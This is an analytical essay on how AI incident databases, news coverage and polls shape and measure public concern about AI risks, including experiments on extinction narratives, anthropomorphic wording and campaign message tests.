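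Merging articles about the same incident stops a famous case from filling the database. When Allaham and colleagues collected the articles behind 529 incidents from 2017 to mid-2023, they found 2,724, or about five per incident. But merging can't correct for incidents that nobody reported. As a hypothetical example, if each reporter on the AI beat had a 1 percent chance of covering any given incident, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them covered it would be about 18 percent with 20 reporters (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 45 percent with 60 (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

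| | Real incidents | Reporters | Articles | Incidents in the database | Articles per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 182 | 1.10 |
| Later year, more reporters | 1,000 | 60 | 600 | 453 | 1.32 |
| Later year, more incidents | 2,490 | 20 | 498 | 453 | 1.10 |

In the second row, the database's count has risen by about 150 percent because there are more reporters, although AI does as much harm as before. The count is the same in the third row, where the harm has grown and the number of reporters hasn't. Someone who sees only the published total can't tell whether the harm or the number of reporters has grown.

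The last column, articles per incident, can partly distinguish extra reporting from extra incidents. The ratio rises when there are more reporters, because their coverage overlaps more, but extra incidents leave it unchanged. A database's editors could publish it every year beside the total, though only as a rough guide, because real reporters copy one another and a single media storm could raise the ratio without any new reporters. They could also roughly correct the count by dividing it by the number of AI articles published that year. Either method would be especially helpful for 2023, when the coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues measured had just grown about sixfold.

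### From the databases to the experts

The totals reach policymakers through reports such as Stanford University's AI Index, a widely cited yearly collection of statistics. The 2025 edition cites the AI Incident Database's count of 233 incidents in 2024, a record and 56 percent more than the year before. Some of that increase is surely real, since far more people were using AI, and some is probably the effect in the second row. A legislator who reads "up 56 percent" cannot tell how much of the increase comes from each.

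Research on AI news can also be circular. Allaham and colleagues searched for articles for their six-country study using 31 terms from the New York Times and nine from the articles behind the AI Incident Database. They offered the results as a source for people who assess AI risks, while warning about national and political bias. A type of harm that reporters had never covered would have been missing from the database and could not have supplied a search term. The general terms probably caught most AI articles anyway, so the effect on that study is likely small. It would be larger for anyone who treated the database as a list of all the dangers that exist.

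Allaham and colleagues make a strong defence of the press. They report that companies assessing their own products tend to concentrate on risks that are fairly easy to fix, while journalists are structurally independent and can reach the people harmed. They cite two investigations, into the Dutch child benefit scandal and into COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. No company would have volunteered the findings of either. The press may well provide the best available record of harms like these.

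News coverage is much less independent when it is about misuse. All nine stories about OpenAI's October report relied on the company's own findings, so a database entry citing all nine would appear to have nine sources but would still depend on one company's findings.

The usual proposal is to require companies to report incidents, as California already does with large developers. Such laws cover incidents that no reporter has heard of, and their definition of an incident doesn't change with the news. But they apply mostly to companies that build the largest models, and the Dutch scandal happened inside a tax office. If officials keep the reports confidential, the public will still depend on the news to learn about incidents.

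Britain's NCSC counts cyberattacks from direct reports rather than news coverage. In the year to the end of August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Sorting by severity keeps a nationwide failure separate from a trivial one, whereas the press-based totals add them together. The count still depends on victims noticing an attack and choosing to report it, and they may be more inclined to do so after a month of frightening headlines.

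## Experiments on what AI risk stories do to readers

If readers of frightening AI stories are more worried than other people, the stories may have worried them, or worried people may have gone looking for such stories. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a survey, but they can with an experiment, because they decide who reads what.

Researchers usually recruit people from a paid online panel and randomly assign each person to one version of a text. A control group often reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions about concern, trust or policy. Random assignment spreads anxious people, programmers and heavy news readers about evenly across the groups. A gap between the groups' average answers must therefore come from the text or from chance, and a statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Many researchers also preregister their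 studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to present a lucky result as the one they were looking for.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Attendees estimated, before and after the event, how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while no self-described experts raised theirs and 20 percent lowered them. The event probably persuaded newcomers, but the survey had no control group, people who choose to attend such a talk are unusually open to its message, and some may have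 given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

Randomised experiments have the same weakness as Kahneman and Tversky's, an artificial setting. Participants read what the researchers give them, though many would have scrolled past it on an ordinary day. A single session also can't show how long an effect lasts or what reading fifty headlines would do. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of studies that followed people over time, which concluded that the effects of news frames can outlast the first exposure.

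### The distraction argument

The best-known of these experiments tests critics' long-standing claim that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already does. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that tales of superintelligence might have this effect. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. One AI expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

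Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, adds the charge that the distraction serves the companies. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making. He starts with the cigarette makers, who met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to dangers far greater than those already documented.

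| Step | Claim | Kayser-Bril's support |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Talk of extinction makes present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem smaller | American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse, but by September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement |
| Rules | Politicians who are looking elsewhere write weaker rules on present harms | Von der Leyen praised voluntary American rules in the same speech and later pushed to water down the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law |
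| Benefit | AI companies gain from weaker rules | The AI Act threatened their earnings |
| Intent | Executives promote talk of extinction for this reason | Executives who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause did not pause |

The argument does not depend on the last step, because talk of extinction could help the companies even if every executive were sincere. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that they agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

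His evidence for the first two steps is mostly timing. ChatGPT came out between the policy documents and the speech, and its release alone could explain the new vocabulary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, raises the same objection to the related claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry. The signers who carried on may have been insincere, or unwilling to stop while their rivals continued.

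Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk, describe a version of the argument that concerns resources. In this version, critics say the debate uses up intellectual, regulatory and material effort that would do more good elsewhere. One example is California's SB 1047, which critics said steered debate towards speculative threats. This example supports the claim that risk talk diverts attention more than it supports the claim that developers benefit, because the bill would have made the largest developers legally liable.

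### Hoes and Gilardi's test

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered experiments, with 10,800 people in all, on whether such narratives draw public attention away from those harms. Study 1 surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 surveyed 4,800 Americans in June.

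Participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group, which saw none. One group's headlines were about existential threats, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

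The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few will appear to be confirmed by chance. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Judgement | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
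|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

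The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one step on the five-step scale, say from "3" to "4", while the other 72 answer as they would have anyway. The average would be the same if 40 readers moved up one step and 12 moved down one, so it can't show who moved.

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the figures in the lower rows should be negative. Only one is, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2. It just missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Weighted by sample size, the two results average to a fall of about 0.1 on the ten-point scale, and a loss of concern that small is still possible. In Study 1, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing present harms as well, which is the opposite of distraction.

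Readers also rated immediate harms as likelier than catastrophe whatever they had seen, so present harms had a comfortable lead to lose.

People have stated the finding more firmly as they have repeated it. The paper's title is categorical, but its results section reports only a lack of "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. But a LessWrong post on the paper, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true".

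The post is close to right about the public's feelings. But Kayser-Bril's argument is mainly about politicians, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. A person can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but a committee that uses its only free afternoon to discuss rogue AI can't also use it to discuss mortgage software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

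Existential risk appeared in only about 2.8 percent of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024, which suggests that editors did not let it crowd out much other coverage. The effect on legislators is harder to judge, but at least some resisted. A committee of Britain's House of Lords said that fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

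Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of months of warnings. Jones (2026) argues in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull The Plug, that after enough announcements of catastrophe, citizens "no longer know what to believe" and start to suspect that every warning hides a share offering. He offers no measurements, but researchers could test this by showing people one warning a week for two months. They could then give them a well-documented report of a present harm and see whether they believe it less than a group that had read about something else.

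### Humanlike and machine-like wording

Critics and defenders of "going rogue" largely shared the assumption that humanlike words change what readers think. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it on American adults between January and May 2026. They took published explanatory articles about language models and about recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or purchases) and edited each set into two versions. Where one version stated that nobody fully understood "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant read seven or eight pages and had to pass a comprehension test.

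After exclusions, 718 people had read one of these four packets. The researchers compared their answers before and after reading on 13 measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between humanlike and plain wording on 12 of the 13 measures. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers.

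One group of questions bears on the complaint that humanlike language shifts blame from the company to the machine. Participants read about small and serious harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by responsibility. The wording of the packets had no detectable effect on the ranking. This is the best available evidence against the complaint, but the packets were calm explainers. None described agents that "felt" frustration or "died", as Patel did in his summary of the Hugging Face breach, and none reported an incident in which a particular company had been careless. A closer test would give two groups accounts of the breach that differ only in their verbs, one using Patel's and the other using those the Associated Press allows, and ask who should pay for the damage.

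To check that reading could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risk. Those readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, and they later used more humanlike language when describing a chatbot in their own words. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, which is surprising given the packet's theme, though the group was small. What a text claimed seems to have mattered more than its choice of verbs. An earlier experiment, which Hou and colleagues cite, likewise found that humanlike wording did not affect trust in AI products overall.

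A German team did find that wording affected trust, though in an unexpected direction. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than physicians did. Some versions described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some as precise and objective, and some as neither. When the article stressed AI's risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 on a seven-point scale. The humanlike description raised it by 0.28, but that increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the article stressed progress, the advantage of machine-like wording disappeared.

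A reporter who replaces "caring" with "precise" has therefore not necessarily made the text neutral, because readers apparently take "precise" as a compliment too. The German study did not test replacing "wanted" with "ran a command", which is a different kind of change. Many of its participants were probably not reading very closely. The researchers had planned to drop anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but they relaxed the rule before analysing the data because it would have removed 73.5 percent of the sample.

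### Risk, benefit and the messenger

The same German readers trusted AI more after the progress article than after the risk article, by 0.43 points when the chatbot had neither kind of description. In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article's framing no longer had a reliable direct effect on their trust in the chatbot, possibly because a few minutes of using it mattered more than the article. The framing did affect how afraid they were after reading, and fear slightly lowered trust.

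Opinions about policy seem harder to move than beliefs about facts. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 American adults a short text on AI's environmental benefits, a text on its energy use, or nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text on energy use lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points, while the text on benefits raised it by 21. The energy text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5.4 points, equivalent to about 3 people in 100 switching from firm opposition to firm support. Support was already fairly high without any text, at 42, which left less room for it to rise.

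The negative text was only about electricity and emissions, but it also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. As with the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1, a warning about one danger seems to have increased concern about others.

Brodeur and colleagues attributed each text either to a scientist or to a news outlet, and the choice made a clear difference to only one of many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. But scientists and journalists are both conventional sources of information about energy, whereas the disputes of September 2026 were about executives with shares to sell and an employee who had given up his. A natural next experiment would attribute the same extinction warning to a chief executive, a researcher who had just resigned, and a university professor with no ties to the industry.

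Some evidence suggests that it would matter who gives the warning. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, and one person in five trusted nobody. Both are surveys, and people can be wrong about whose warnings would influence them. Zhang (2026) has published data from a Chinese experiment that gave each of 635 adults information on AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, but the dataset does not include an analysis.

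*How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed increased support for research on socially useful AI. The effect was indirect and came from changing how much agreement people thought there was. A joint warning such as the Center for AI Safety's statement might work the same way, but the experiments did not test one.

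### Message tests by campaigners

University researchers mostly test whether a text has an effect, while campaigners test their own drafts to decide which to use. These in-house results can be useful, but the campaigners choose which messages to test and which results to publish, and they have a reason to find that something works.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, covers tests of scripts in favour of safety rules. In a dial test, focus group participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the writers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Engagious reports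 a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that many participants, most of whom had never heard of the breach, were horrified.

The July result fits the suspicion that warnings from people who sell a product sound like advertising. The improvement in August is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants were not randomly assigned to the scripts, and Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their scores. The writers had also changed other parts of the script, for example by dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The last session was on 20 August, six days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full accounts, so these audiences reacted to an early version of the story.

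The most useful finding for legislators may be that participants supported six specific measures, such as incident reports and a way to switch systems off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". If these results hold in larger samples, campaigners can win support for such rules without persuading anyone that extinction is likely.

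### Does talk of extinction build a movement?

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that mentioning extinction doesn't build lasting engagement and that campaigns should start with jobs and children. They accept that the danger is real, and their disagreement is about tactics. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI.

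An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four random messages and asked which was most and which least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

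This method ranks messages but can't measure their effect, because some theme always has to come last. If 12 people in 100 signed a petition after jobs messages, 8 after extinction messages and 2 after no message, extinction would still come last in this test despite quadrupling the number of signatures. The test had no group without a message, and nobody signed anything. With only three messages, one badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the whole mental health theme. The winning theme also has a weakness. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

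Trippenbach and colleagues also propose that extinction scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers with no link to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. As further support, they show that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

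The blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a story in which everyone dies has no survivor to root for and leaves the reader powerless. But it also credits the three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with winning public backing from more than a hundred British parliamentarians with the catastrophic case. A message that fails with the public may work on legislators, who can do something about the risk.

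The response to Coxon's resignation looks like a counterexample, with its record Wikipedia traffic, book sales and unexpected donations. Trippenbach and colleagues can answer that they never denied such messages attract attention. Their claim is that the attention doesn't last, and they name better measures than searches, including repeated surveys and records of donations and membership. Several results would count against them:

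- Searches for "AI regulation" stay well above their August 2026 level into spring 2027, without a new scandal to explain it.
- Groups that campaign on extinction keep most of the members and monthly donors who joined in September.
- A randomised trial finds that an extinction message leads more people to sign a real petition, or to write to a representative, than a jobs message does.

Hoes and Gilardi included a version of the last measure by asking some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article does not report a result for it.

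Even a lasting rise would be open to dispute, because Coxon's warning came after a real break-in he could cite. A supporter of Trippenbach and colleagues could say that the breach had made extinction concrete, as their title recommends. An experiment could separate the effects of the warning and the breach by randomly assigning readers to four groups, which would read an extinction warning, an account of the breach, both, or neither. If the warning had no effect alone but added a good deal to the effect of the breach account, campaigners would have reason to keep extinction in the message and put the incident first.

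## What surveys show about public and expert opinion

Trippenbach and colleagues named repeated surveys among the measures that would show whether alarm about AI lasts. Pollsters have run many surveys on AI but have rarely asked the same question in the same words over several years. Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run statistics, notes that most surveys provide only "a snapshot at a single point in time". *What does the public think about AI*, GovAI's review of polls, found mixed evidence even on whether people feel more positive or more negative about AI, with results varying from one survey to the next.

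### The end of the human race, in six waves

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked again that November. The trade site MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025, 2026) published the later ones.

| Interviews | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
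|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then climbed back. To tell whether such a change is real, a reader needs the margin of error, which measures the effect of chance in who ends up in a sample. If chance is the only source of error, a poll with a margin of 4 points will land within 4 points of the true figure 95 times in 100. The difference between two polls has a larger margin because chance affects both. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so for two polls of about 1,100 people, each with a margin of roughly 4 points, the margin on the difference is about 5.5 points. The nine-point rise since late 2024 is well outside that margin, but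 the two-point rise since June 2025 is within it.

A journalist could therefore report a surge of fear by starting a chart in late 2024, or no change in three years by starting it in April 2023. YouGov did the April 2023 interviews less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, so that baseline may already reflect a burst of coverage.

The series is also not perfectly consistent in where it places the extinction question. It was the last of three questions in April 2023 and the 30th in April 2026, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance, lost jobs, and whether people trusted AI or military leaders more with decisions about deadly force. Thinking about harms for half an hour could make extinction seem more plausible, or far-fetched by comparison.

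"Concerned" is an ambiguous word too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent may be very concerned because everybody would die, while someone who thinks extinction is likely in 500 years may not be. People can also be concerned about several things at once. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. A few weeks later, 45 percent were concerned about AI doing so. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The gap is small enough to be chance, but "AI" may also bring to mind a particular story that "a technology" doesn't.

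### Two parties moving in opposite directions

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in its latest results, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

That month's warnings may not explain the rise among liberals, because a similar split had appeared by June, before the public knew about the Hugging Face breach. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nationally, the share saying "more concerned" has hardly changed, at 52 percent in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026)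 reports that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans. The changes were largest among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

The Democrats' figure was flat until 2024 and rose in both surveys after President Trump, who favours fast development, returned to office. If news coverage were frightening everybody about equally, both parties' figures would have risen. People seem more likely to have been following their party's politicians than the news, though many would have learned the politicians' views from the news, and Pew did not test either explanation.

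Reports differ on how closely views of AI follow party lines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that they "don't closely follow age or partisanship", based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults conducted on 16 to 18 September. YouGov began another poll, for The Economist, on 18 September. In that poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two polls had different questions, and the parties may well agree that AI could do harm while disagreeing about how much.

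### The three-point rise in September

Since March 2026, Ipsos has asked Americans for Reuters what effect AI is having on society. In a four-day poll ending on 20 September, 39 percent said the effect was negative, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure yet, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The poll took place in the second week after Coxon's resignation.

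The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. Reuters gave no sample size for the August poll, and the omission matters because the polls Ipsos runs for the agency vary in size. In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,262 people for one poll, with a margin of 2.8 points, and 4,531 for another, with a margin of 1.5.

- If the August poll was an ordinary one, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 2.8²), or 4.1 points.
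- If it was a large one, the margin is √(3² + 1.5²), or 3.4 points.

A three-point rise is within the margin of error. Even if opinion had not changed, two ordinary polls would differ by three points or more about one time in seven. September's record high is also weak evidence that opinion changed. If Ipsos asked the question every month, September's result was only the seventh, and the last of seven results would be the highest one time in seven even if opinion had stayed the same.

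September's coverage may still have had an effect. With two ordinary polls, the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Reuters would have needed to survey well over 2,000 people in each month to detect a three-point change.

Larger changes in public opinion came before Coxon resigned. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to hurt society more than help it rose from 44 to 52 percent in a year. The interviews ended on 10 August, four weeks before the resignation. Quinnipiac University (2026) and Gallup (2026) recorded similar rises.

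| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34%, December 2024 | 46%, April 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| AP-NORC | AI will do more to hurt society | 44%, 2025 | 52%, August 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
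| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative effect on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

Gallup's figure had been 40 percent in 2023, so it fell and then recovered, much as YouGov's extinction figure did. The public had probably been growing more negative about AI for at least a year before the September coverage, from a low point in concern in late 2024 or 2025. Worry about jobs is a likely reason, given the size of the increase Quinnipiac found.

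Reporters sometimes misstate changes in survey results by confusing percentages with percentage points. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, wrote that "14% more" Americans than a year earlier expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The share had risen 14 percentage points, from 56 to 70 percent, which is a 25 percent increase, so the wording understated the change.

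### Four polls that don't make a line

Several pollsters asked about extinction in 2026, and their results differ wildly.

| Poll | Interviews | People | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concerned about the possibility | 45% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
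| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October | Adults | High risk | 33% |

Jain (2026) reported the poll for The Argument, an American magazine, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down Politico's results, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the October figures.

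The differences between these polls are better explained by where each pollster drew the line between worried and unworried than by changes in opinion. If the polls were tracking real changes in opinion, fear of extinction would have dropped by two-fifths between April and June, more than doubled by mid-September, and then fallen by almost half within weeks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could honestly tell Politico's pollster that the risk was moderate, since that is a large chance of everyone dying. The same person would have told The Argument's pollster that extinction was unlikely.

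Politico's 63 percent consists of 17 percent who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Counting only the first two groups gives 37 percent, much nearer to October's 33 percent. A majority was also not new. Android Central (2025) had reported a poll for Yahoo in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity some day. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so some people apparently held both views. The two are compatible, because a person could use a fairly unintelligent AI to do something terrible. Respondents to CBS's poll were more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI doing so on its own.

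Politico fairly summarised its result as 63 percent saying AI "could destroy humanity one day". Other outlets added emotions when they retold it. Common Dreams wrote that the 63 percent "fear" that AI could end humanity. The technology site Futurism went further with Landymore's (2026) *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treated the figure as a reminder of the "almost unfathomable depth of negative opinion about AI". But Politico's answers measured how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it. When YouGov let people pick any number of words for their feelings about AI in April, 54 percent chose "cautious", while "scared" and "hopeful" each got 23 percent.

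The Blaze, a conservative site, emphasised that both sides of politics "have the same fear". The same share of each side, 17 percent, chose "almost certainly", but 72 percent on the left saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61 percent on the right.

The number of answer choices can affect a poll's results even more than the wording. In Reuters's September poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 percent thought the effect was positive, and half chose neither. In October's poll for ABC and the Post, 57 percent judged AI bad for society and 42 percent judged it good, leaving almost nobody in the middle. Ipsos conducted both polls. Anyone who put them on one chart could report either an 18-point rise in hostility to AI or a 31-point rise in goodwill. Most people who chose neither side seem to lean towards AI when pressed.

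### Believing in extinction without voting on it

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6 percent named AI, although 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Twenty-five percent of voters held that belief but did not name AI.

Jain's headline said that people who expect extinction "don't care", which is unfair to them. Someone who has to choose two issues may put rent and a parent's medical bills first and still care a good deal about extinction. But the numbers do suggest that the belief has little influence on priorities. If 27 percent of respondents expect extinction and 25 percent expect it but leave AI off their list, then about 2 percent expect it and list AI. That is about 7 percent of those who expect extinction. Another 4 percent of respondents listed AI without expecting extinction, which is about 5 percent of everyone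 else. Because the published figures are rounded, the two rates may be identical.

The 6 percent is the more relevant number for agenda-setting, because McCombs and Shaw asked voters which issues were key, not how dangerous each one was. On their account, an issue with little coverage should rank low whatever people believe about it. AI extinction fit that pattern in June 2026, having appeared in only a few percent of AI articles when researchers last counted. Belief in the extinction risk could come from sources other than the news, including films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press about "Terminator", in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added, "People relate to that". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

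Theusch's next remark, in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, suggests a different reason for the gap. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. AP-NORC found in the same October poll that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have no reason to let it decide their vote, even if it frightens them. More coverage would not change that unless it also explained who was proposing what.

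If a lack of coverage kept AI off people's lists of top issues, September's coverage should have moved it up, but David Shor's polling that month showed growing attention and still a low rank. If the reason was the lack of a political choice, AI should have risen only once candidates took clearly different positions, as they did on data centers. The midterm exit polls can't settle which of the two explanations is right, because people can call any number of issues major. Repeating The Argument's top-two question with the same wording could provide better evidence.

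Jain himself doubts that AI's low priority means much. He compared AI with abortion, where polls before 2022 gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Voters had treated the ruling as a distant possibility until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to the public in the same way. The Hugging Face breach apparently did not have that effect, since most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of it.

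### After September

The September coverage did reach the public. In the Reuters poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and some of these respondents may have seen only a headline, while others may have read Amodei's essay. Still, the poll is better evidence of the episode's reach than post views or book sales.

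Opinion had not reversed by October. AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 27 percent thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the ABC poll, extinction came last among the risks that people rated as high, behind hacking of secure systems (73 percent), the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent) and growing inequality (54 percent). Hoes and Gilardi's participants had also ranked present harms above catastrophe. But these polls differ too much from September's to show whether concern had faded a little, held steady or grown.

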